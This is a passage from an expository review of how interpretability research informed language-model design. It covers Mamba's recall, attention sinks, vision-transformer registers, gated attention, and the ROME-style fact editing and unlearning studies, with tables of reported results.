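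Simran Arora and colleagues made the most useful diagnosis, also without looking inside a network. They found the recall gap by sorting prediction errors on ordinary text, and explained it with mathematics and toy experiments. By contrast, good results on tasks inspired by induction heads had encouraged the belief that the gap was nearly closed.

Orgad and colleagues describe interpretability as "directly influencing" Mamba, which fairly describes Gu and Dao's stated motivation but overstates what interpretability contributed. It mainly gave designers a reason to take one old toy problem seriously, because Olsson and colleagues had connected that problem to an ability that people valued in large models. This probably made a real difference to H3. It made less difference to Mamba, although Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's and may have inherited some of the benefit. A firmer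 answer would need a comparison with designers who had the same toy tasks but didn't know about induction heads, and nobody has run one.

### The objection that such work speeds up AI progress

Some AI safety researchers are concerned by this kind of contribution. Olsson and colleagues presented mechanistic interpretability as a way to address language models' safety problems. Nine months later, Fu and colleagues were using the result to build language models that generate text faster. If AI capabilities are already advancing faster than the means of controlling them, publishing such findings could widen that gap. Orgad and colleagues call this the "dual use" problem. They reply that interpretability should serve the people who use AI, and that these people benefit from better performance as well as greater safety. This won't persuade someone who thinks faster progress is itself dangerous,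 because they dispute that better performance is a benefit.

Another objection is that findings from small models rarely affect the most advanced systems. Mamba is some evidence against this, since it matched a strong modern transformer recipe at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters and generated text five times as fast. But 1.3 billion parameters is still small for a language model, and models without attention had poor recall, which limited how far they could replace transformers.

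A better reply is that researchers would have developed these architectures at about the same time without interpretability. The history of the toy tasks and of gating supports this, at least for Mamba. But interpretability researchers who make this argument can't also take much credit for Mamba or cite it as proof that their work is useful.

The same kind of research also helps people understand new architectures after they are built. Patching showed that Mamba and a transformer can both do well on a recall task while storing the information in different places. This matters for monitoring models through their activations, because a tool that looks for the key's information at the value token would find it in the transformer but not in Mamba.

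## Attention sinks in language and image models

Hybrid architectures kept attention for recall, but most heads in a large transformer use little of their attention weight for that. They put most of it on the first token of the text, which is often only a marker for the beginning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that do this in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model (8 billion parameters), 46% of heads put more than 80% of their weight on the first token on average. In the largest (405 billion), 78% did. Several recent models contain parts that remove sinks or make them unnecessary, though researchers did not always have an explanation for sinks before they introduced these parts.

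### Why the weight goes to the first token

An attention head converts its scores $s_{ij}$ into weights using the softmax function, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$. Suppose a head scores three tokens at −5 each because none of them is relevant. Each exponential is 0.0067 and their sum is 0.020, so each token gets a weight of 0.33. Scores of +5 would give the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights always sum to one, even when none of the tokens is relevant, so some tokens must still receive weight.

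If the first token's score rises to −2, the weights become 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head then adds mostly the first token's value vector, the transformed vector that a head copies from a position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so the head has almost no effect when it gives the first token most of the weight.

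Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and hardly any elsewhere.

The first token is a convenient sink because every other token can attend to it, while a token in the middle is available only to the tokens after it. The first token's meaning is unimportant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and the model still attended heavily to the line breaks.

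### Keeping the first tokens in memory

Xiao and colleagues wanted language models to run indefinitely, as in a day-long conversation. One obvious method, window attention, stops the store of keys and values from growing with the text by keeping only those of the most recent tokens. But with a window of 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book, which means its predictions were useless.

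The softmax formula explains the collapse. In the example above, discarding the first token leaves two tokens with equal scores, and each one's weight rises from 0.045 to 0.5. Heads that had been inactive now add a strong mixture of irrelevant vectors. Xiao and colleagues' fix, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens permanently, plus the latest 1,020. Perplexity on the book fell to 5.40, or 5.60 when line breaks replaced the original four tokens. The method also numbers tokens by their place in memory, so the distances between them never exceed those used in training.

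Four tokens were necessary because these models had no consistent first token in training and had spread the sink over several. Xiao and colleagues checked this by training two models of 160 million parameters, one with the same learned token at the start of every sample. That model needed only the learned token for stable streaming, while the ordinary model needed several tokens.

StreamingLLM worked without further training on four families of models, and perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. It nearly matched the perplexity of the only alternative of acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window for every new token, and generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast. With StreamingLLM, Llama 2 70B correctly answered 91.4% of easy science questions in a continuous stream, compared with 91.3% when it saw each question separately and 0.1% with plain window attention.

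With this method, the model still cannot remember the discarded text. If a character's name appears only in chapter one, the model cannot look it up in chapter ten. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, every answer lay just 20 lines before the question. Keeping a larger number of recent tokens did not always help. Llama 2 7B's perplexity worsened from 9.08 with 2,044 recent tokens to 9.59 with 4,092.

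Xiao and colleagues report that they saw the collapse, looked at the attention weights, and designed the repair from what they found. Someone could have found the same repair by trying different sets of tokens to keep, but the explanation gave a reason to keep tokens that look useless. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) still credits the repair with solving the collapse.

### Background patches in image models

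A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each patch as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described a related oddity in these models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, which appeared in the same month as StreamingLLM. They had noticed that LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches, worked well with DINO but badly with its successor DINOv2, a strong image model from Meta.

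About 2% of the patch vectors in DINOv2's output were roughly ten times as long as the rest. Most of these outliers came from patches of plain background that closely resembled their neighbours. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training.

Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what information the outliers contained. A probe recovered a patch's position in the image 42% of the time from a normal patch but only 23% of the time from an outlier. Probes did better with outliers when the task required information about the whole image. A probe identified the model of an aircraft 79% of the time from a single outlier vector, compared with 17% from a single normal patch vector. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network discards the contents of redundant patches and reuses the space to store information about the whole image.

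They therefore gave the network extra learned tokens, called registers, which it can use as spare space and discards at the output. A single register removed the outliers from the patches. They used four in most experiments, which added less than 2% to the computation. The table compares models trained without and with registers. DeiT-III learns from labels, OpenCLIP from captions, and DINOv2 from images alone.

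| Benchmark | DeiT-III | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.7 → 84.7 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| ADE20k, labelling regions | 38.9 → 39.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 46.6 → 47.9 |
| NYUd, depth error (lower is better) | 0.511 → 0.512 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 0.378 → 0.366 |
| VOC 2007, finding objects with LOST | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.8 → 37.1 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| VOC 2012, finding objects with LOST | 13.1 → 32.7 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 40.2 → 60.0 |
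| COCO 20k, finding objects with LOST | 10.7 → 25.1 | 31.0 → 27.9 | 26.9 → 42.0 |

The large gains are all in finding objects, the task where the fault had shown up. OpenCLIP got slightly worse even at this task. Darcet and colleagues had run LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors, which were already free of the outliers. DINOv2 with registers still scored lower than the original DINO, which scores 61.9 on VOC 2007.

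In this case, the diagnosis clearly came before the design. A 2020 paper had already used extra memory tokens for translation, but the diagnosis gave researchers a reason to add them to image models. *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, includes four registers by default.

### Whether the two phenomena are one

The outlying patches and the first token of a text seem to be two versions of the same phenomenon. Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues tested this in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) by studying individual activations. They found that in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, at most four of some 40,000 activations were enormous, the largest over 10,000 times the median. These massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In later layers, attention concentrated on those tokens.

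Setting the two massive activations in Llama 2 13B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left it at 4.88. The model therefore depends on these activations but not on their variation, so they act as constants, or biases. To confirm this, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. It performed as well as the ordinary model and developed no massive activations.

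They found similar constants in image models. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, the massive activations had moved into one of the four registers. When they replaced every register's contents with an average over 10,000 images, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. A probe can find information about the image in a register, but ImageNet classification does not depend on it. The repair worked, but Darcet and colleagues' explanation, that the network needs the space for such information, was probably wrong in part. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) likewise suggests that the main role of registers may be to hold large activations.

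Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but they are separate phenomena. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the link to the rescaling step that transformers apply before each layer:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$. The vectors (3000, 1, 2) and (3000, 5, −4) both become approximately (1.73, 0, 0). The massive entry wipes out whatever distinguished the two tokens and leaves a constant vector, which heads can easily learn to find.

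Shangwen Sun and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a strong sink.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional rescaling of each layer's output, with input rescaling only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Training loss counted only from the 1,024th token onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

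The change to rescaling nearly eliminated massive activations but left the sinks in place. The change to the training loss removed most of the sinks, while massive activations grew tenfold. Neither change harmed perplexity. The general claim that attention needs a constant it can default to therefore holds for images as well as text, but massive activations are only one way for a network to produce that constant. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also cautions that, in both language and image models, two sinks that look alike may serve different functions.

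Massive activations cause practical problems for engineers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that those in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and produced infinite values. Massive activations also make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely.

### A gate for each head

If a head uses a sink to switch itself off, a designer can give it a proper switch. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this for Alibaba's Qwen models. They multiplied the output $Y$ of the attention heads by a gate:

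$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $X$ contains the layer's input vectors, $W_\theta$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 makes the head's output close to 0, whatever its attention weights are.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. The models in the table have 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

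| Gate | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8 | 46.7% |
| Separate value for every entry of every head | 5.761 | 60.8 | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 5.792 | 60.1 | 7.3% |
| Same values for all heads | 5.801 | 60.1 | 30.1% |
| Separate values, restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 45.1% |

The best gate also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.9% to 55.3%. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because perplexity fell only to 5.953 when Qiu and colleagues used the same number of parameters for additional attention heads instead. In a separate test with a deep model of 1.7 billion parameters, the gate allowed training to succeed at a high learning rate where it had otherwise failed completely.

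It is less clear that these gains come from removing the sink. The gate restricted to values above 0.5 cannot reduce a head's output to zero, and it barely reduced the sink, yet it achieved about half of the improvement in perplexity. When all heads shared one set of gate values, the model kept most of its sink and achieved 85% of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues offer a second explanation. In ordinary attention, two matrix multiplications have nothing non-linear between them, so they are equivalent to a single, more limited one. Any gate between them lets the layer compute a wider range of functions. The steadier training may have another cause, because the gate reduced the largest activations from about 1,050 to 94, and smaller numbers cause smaller rounding errors.

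The sink may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained a gated model and an ordinary one to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended both to 128,000 by a method that needs no further training. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, before the extension. At 128,000 tokens, after the extension, they scored 58.8 and 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly when the position numbering changes, but they have no rigorous explanation.

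Qiu and colleagues describe finding the explanation after the design. They set out to learn what gates do in attention, found the best position by comparison, noticed that most gate values were close to zero, and only then checked the sink. But they cite an earlier paper, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), in which the explanation came first. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort gated attention so that heads could do nothing, in order to remove extreme activations from smaller text and image models. Interpretability therefore led to a similar gate two years earlier, but the large-scale evidence that persuaded people to use it came from trial and comparison.

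Alibaba has since put the gate into Qwen3.5, in the quarter of the layers that use full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Reducing sinks is now also a reason to adopt the gate, and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) includes it specifically for that purpose. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), published in November, it was still an open question how the gate suppresses the sink without simply shrinking everything.

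### Learned sink terms

A cheaper solution is to change the softmax formula so that the weights no longer have to sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Each head learns its own number $b$. With $b = 0$ and three scores of −5, each weight is 0.0066 and the total is 0.02, so the head can ignore all three tokens. OpenAI used this method in its open models of August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b &amp; gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likens it to attention sinks and to "off-by-one" attention, a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller that fixes $b$ at 0.

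Xiaomi adopted the same term for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters in which most layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the term on a model with 32 billion parameters. With full attention in every layer, the model scored 57.3 on MMLU. Short windows in most layers lowered the score to 54.9, and adding the sink term raised it to 58.3. The term also improved scores for general reasoning and competition mathematics, but made no difference on GSM8K. This is good evidence that the term works, because nothing else changed between the last two versions. The explanation for StreamingLLM's success would predict this benefit, because short windows make the first token unavailable for most of a text. Xiaomi calls the theory unsettled and relies on the measurements.

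The term replaces only part of what a sink does. It has no value vector, so a head can use it to add nothing but not to add a constant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proposes that OpenAI's models still rely on massive activations at the first token to add a constant.

### What sinks are for, and what removing them costs

Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink does no mixing. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker. The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models, and they found this in the Llama family.

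Two research groups agree that attention sinks keep unwanted information out, but disagree about whether long texts create the need for them. Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with texts of 128 tokens, and many more with longer texts. Shangwen Sun and colleagues used much larger models and found little difference between maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens. In their experiments, the sinks mostly vanished when short contexts no longer counted in training. They conclude that sinks help attention heads concentrate on nearby words.

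Taking away a model's fixed start marker after training does far more harm than training without one. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from a model trained with it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, or from a perplexity of about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without a fixed marker reached a loss of 2.70, but it still formed a sink on whichever token came first. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that ordinary attention cannot do certain trigger-dependent tasks without sinks. The proof does not apply to models with gates or learned terms, because these change the attention mechanism.

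Models trained with a gate from the start seem to lose little or no performance. Shangwen Sun and colleagues' gated model had a sink ratio of 4.5% and a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 without the gate. A gate that did not depend on the input left the ratio at 42%, which is good evidence that sinks serve as a switch that responds to the text. However, perplexity is a weak test of lost ability, since it also failed to reveal the poor recall of models without attention.

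In other experiments, removing sinks did sometimes hurt performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating sinks completely made performance consistently worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. In models that handle sound and video as well as text, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing some sink heads helped and removing others did harm, even when their attention to the sink was equally strong. Attention weights alone therefore don't show which heads are safe to remove.

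Removing sinks from a trained model is not dangerous in every kind of language model. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several passes, and each position can attend to those on both sides. Their sinks move or disappear between passes, and hiding the strongest ones causes only minor losses, according to research that *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that changing the training objective, but not the architecture, removes almost all of the sink. It also warns that removing the sink may not help a model use the middle of a long document, which models tend to neglect, because the two problems may have separate causes.

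## Locating facts in a language model and editing them

Gates and sink terms go into a model before training, but its facts need changing afterwards, because some go out of date and others were wrong from the start. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive. If the model keeps each fact in a particular place, an engineer could find that place and rewrite it. Researchers call this model editing, and their tests of whether finding the place helps are unusually direct.

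### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts with causal tracing, a form of patching. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", and ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
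2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but return one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information that matters for the answer.

They repeated the third run for every token and layer, using 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward layers. Restoring their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

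Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. If this matrix $W$ works as a memory, it takes a key vector $k$ that identifies the subject and returns a value vector $v = Wk$ that contains the subject's properties. These keys and values are different from those in attention.

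To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs the subject's key, $k_*$. It gets this by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. Finally, ROME replaces $W$ with

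$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys of a large sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. Suppose for simplicity that $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$ is unaffected, but one with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of the change. An edit to the Space Needle could therefore move similar landmarks too. Including $C^{-1}$ reduces this risk by directing the change away from patterns that many keys share.

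Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The last column is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable.

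| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a second network that predicts weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. The contrast was even larger in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where plain fine-tuning left 10.3% of answers about similar subjects intact and ROME left 78.9%. Human readers rated text from models edited with ROME as more consistent with the new fact, but slightly less fluent, than text from models given limited fine-tuning.

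The formula needs only a matrix, so it can be used on other architectures. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several of the matrices in Mamba. The locations do not carry over in the same way, so editing Mamba first required tracing where it recalls facts.

### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers. On average over many facts, edits worked best in roughly the layers that tracing had identified, and they took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But the averages can match even if tracing gives no useful information about any particular fact.

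Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore made the comparison one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and then applied ROME separately at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

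Locating a fact by tracing was little help in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could still change them at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

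These percentages make tracing look worse than they should. ROME averaged more than 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from the poor results at the last layer. The result is more convincing in a wider set of experiments, which covered four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

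Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, an artificial task that closely copied the tracing procedure. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. Some users of ROME now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgements, uses the default layer in a standard software package.

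### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what other layers add. If layers 16 to 20 push the answer towards Seattle, an edit at layer 6 can still push it further towards Paris. ROME's search for $v_*$ makes this more likely, because it scores each candidate by the model's final answer, with the rest of the network running as usual. The search can therefore find a vector that overrides the old fact without changing the weights that store it.

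Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, so it is compatible with much of their account. But it means a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a broader behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered the model towards truthful answers by adding vectors at those heads. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones. They then used training to find the best possible change at each set of heads. With these changes, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as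 well as fine-tuning. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each as effective, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes. The chosen heads had seemed special because the original method of calculating the vectors was far from the best available.

### Tracing and editing as different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing does show where information about a fact travels while the model runs, but that editing requires knowing where a change will best alter the answer. Tracing also helped more generally by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, since ROME works better on average when it edits the representation at that token than at others.

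This defends tracing as an explanation but gives up the practical claim that made it attractive, that finding a particular fact shows where to change it. It leaves only a general rule about which token and which kind of layer to use. That rule has been valuable, but researchers needed to discover it only once, and they can apply it without locating the fact they want to edit.

The other reply is that tracing measured the wrong thing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds on research suggesting that, when a model recalls a fact, some feed-forward layers look up the subject's attributes and later components extract the one needed to answer the prompt. Tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it tends to pick out the extraction components. Editing those components may block one way of retrieving a fact without removing the fact itself.

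Guo and colleagues searched for the lookup stage in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a set of athletes and their sports. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of those layers to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in places chosen by causal tracing or at random, and they also fine-tuned the whole model.

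Edits guided by tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues' finding. Edits to the lookup layers did much better. When the questions were made multiple choice, models edited this way gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited any other way. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

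This is good evidence that a better explanation can lead to a better edit. The advantage was smaller when Guo and colleagues reassigned every athlete in a sport, and most choices of location did about equally well in that test. They also had to analyze the model manually to find the lookup layers, and they needed a different procedure for CounterFact because its answers do not fall into a few categories that a probe can learn.

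### Unlearning when the location is known

Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. It gives researchers a clearer test of whether location matters, because they can plant knowledge in weights they choose and then try to remove it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used facts about invented authors to test whether knowing where a model stores facts helps to remove them. They trained two models on facts about most of these authors, then taught the models about the rest by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors in their feed-forward layers. They then tried to remove the facts about this second group by applying four unlearning methods either to those vectors or to a different 10%. Using the true location made no significant difference to the balance between forgetting the second group and remembering the first. In a separate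 comparison, three existing methods for locating knowledge did worse on this balance than a random choice of vectors.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the location scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, models treated with the simple method also leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method protected numerical details equally well.

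The two results can both be right, because Lee and colleagues only measured what models answered after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the knowledge back. A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods mostly suppress the vectors that encode a concept without changing them much, and that deleting the vectors does remove the knowledge.

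Location therefore seems to matter more for making a change permanent than for changing an answer. The evidence is incomplete, since Boglioni and colleagues' main comparison did not apply the same simple method to a random set of weights. Some of the resistance to leaks may come from the method itself, or from changing fewer weights, rather than from their location. Planted knowledge may also be easier to isolate than knowledge from ordinary training, which may be spread across a network.

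The side effects of removing knowledge from a model may depend on how that knowledge overlaps with other knowledge, as well as on where it is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. Models with less overlap between their internal representations lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Training models to keep knowledge separate may therefore be easier than separating it afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues similarly suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training.

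### Editing many facts

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and it edits only one at a time. Their next method, MEMIT, edits many together and spreads the changes over several layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, express the aim of many such methods as choosing a change $\Delta$ to the weights that minimises

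$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2.$$

The first sum makes the keys of edited facts produce the desired outputs $m_i$. The second penalises changes to the outputs for a sample of other keys, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. AlphaEdit, a 2025 successor, projects the change onto directions that those other keys do not use, which makes $\Delta k_j$ zero for the knowledge it is supposed to protect.

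The protection depends on how well the keys are separated. Boglioni and colleagues used AlphaEdit to erase email addresses, a related but different task from replacing facts, and it was the least effective of the methods they tested. When they made the edits stronger, the model lost details it was supposed to keep almost as fast as those they were trying to erase.

### Tests that resemble real use

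Published success rates for editing methods are often close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that these rates depend on unusually lenient tests. Many tests use teacher forcing, which feeds the model each correct token of the answer before it predicts the next. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first token wrong, it still receives the correct one before predicting the second. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have made after that point. In one of the paper's examples, an edited model gave Röntgen's name correctly and then kept repeating it.

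They built a new benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 ordinary questions and edited each model to correct its own mistakes. The edited models then had to write complete answers without a preset stopping point, and another language model judged whether the answers were right. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. GRACE and WISE add separate memory modules for edits, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. The last two columns show results after 1,000 edits in a row.

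| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

Single edits scored 38.5% on average. A large part of the problem was that models did not end their answers at the right point. In Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 78.3% when the testers cut answers to the correct length and 55.6% when the model had to stop by itself.

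Repeated editing did more damage. When Yang and colleagues edited 100 facts with MEMIT in five batches, each new batch disrupted the earlier ones, and later edits became less effective. MEMIT worked best when it made all its edits at once, but no method they tested with batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B.

Tests of whether an edit damages other knowledge are also flawed. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's answers to 2,000 supposedly unrelated questions from the popular ZsRE benchmark matched the official ones only 33% of the time before any editing. On the questions where they didn't match, the model still scored 37.6% under teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier parts of the official answer and so makes later parts easier to guess. CounterFact's score for similar subjects is also too lenient. It checks only whether the model prefers the old object to the new one,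 so it can miss a change to a third answer. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's full set of probabilities before and after an edit, which requires no official answer.

### Implied facts, fine-tuning and prompts

People who correct a fact usually want its consequences to change too. ROME cannot guarantee this, because its edit takes effect only when the model processes a key similar to $k_*$, which normally happens when the subject's name appears in the text. A question about Seattle's most famous landmark does not contain the words "Space Needle", so a model edited to place the tower in Paris may still answer "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. They also warn that an edited model will generate plausible but made-up details around the new fact. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's profession to medical researcher,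 GPT-2 XL wrote that he had often worked with the physician Joseph Lister.

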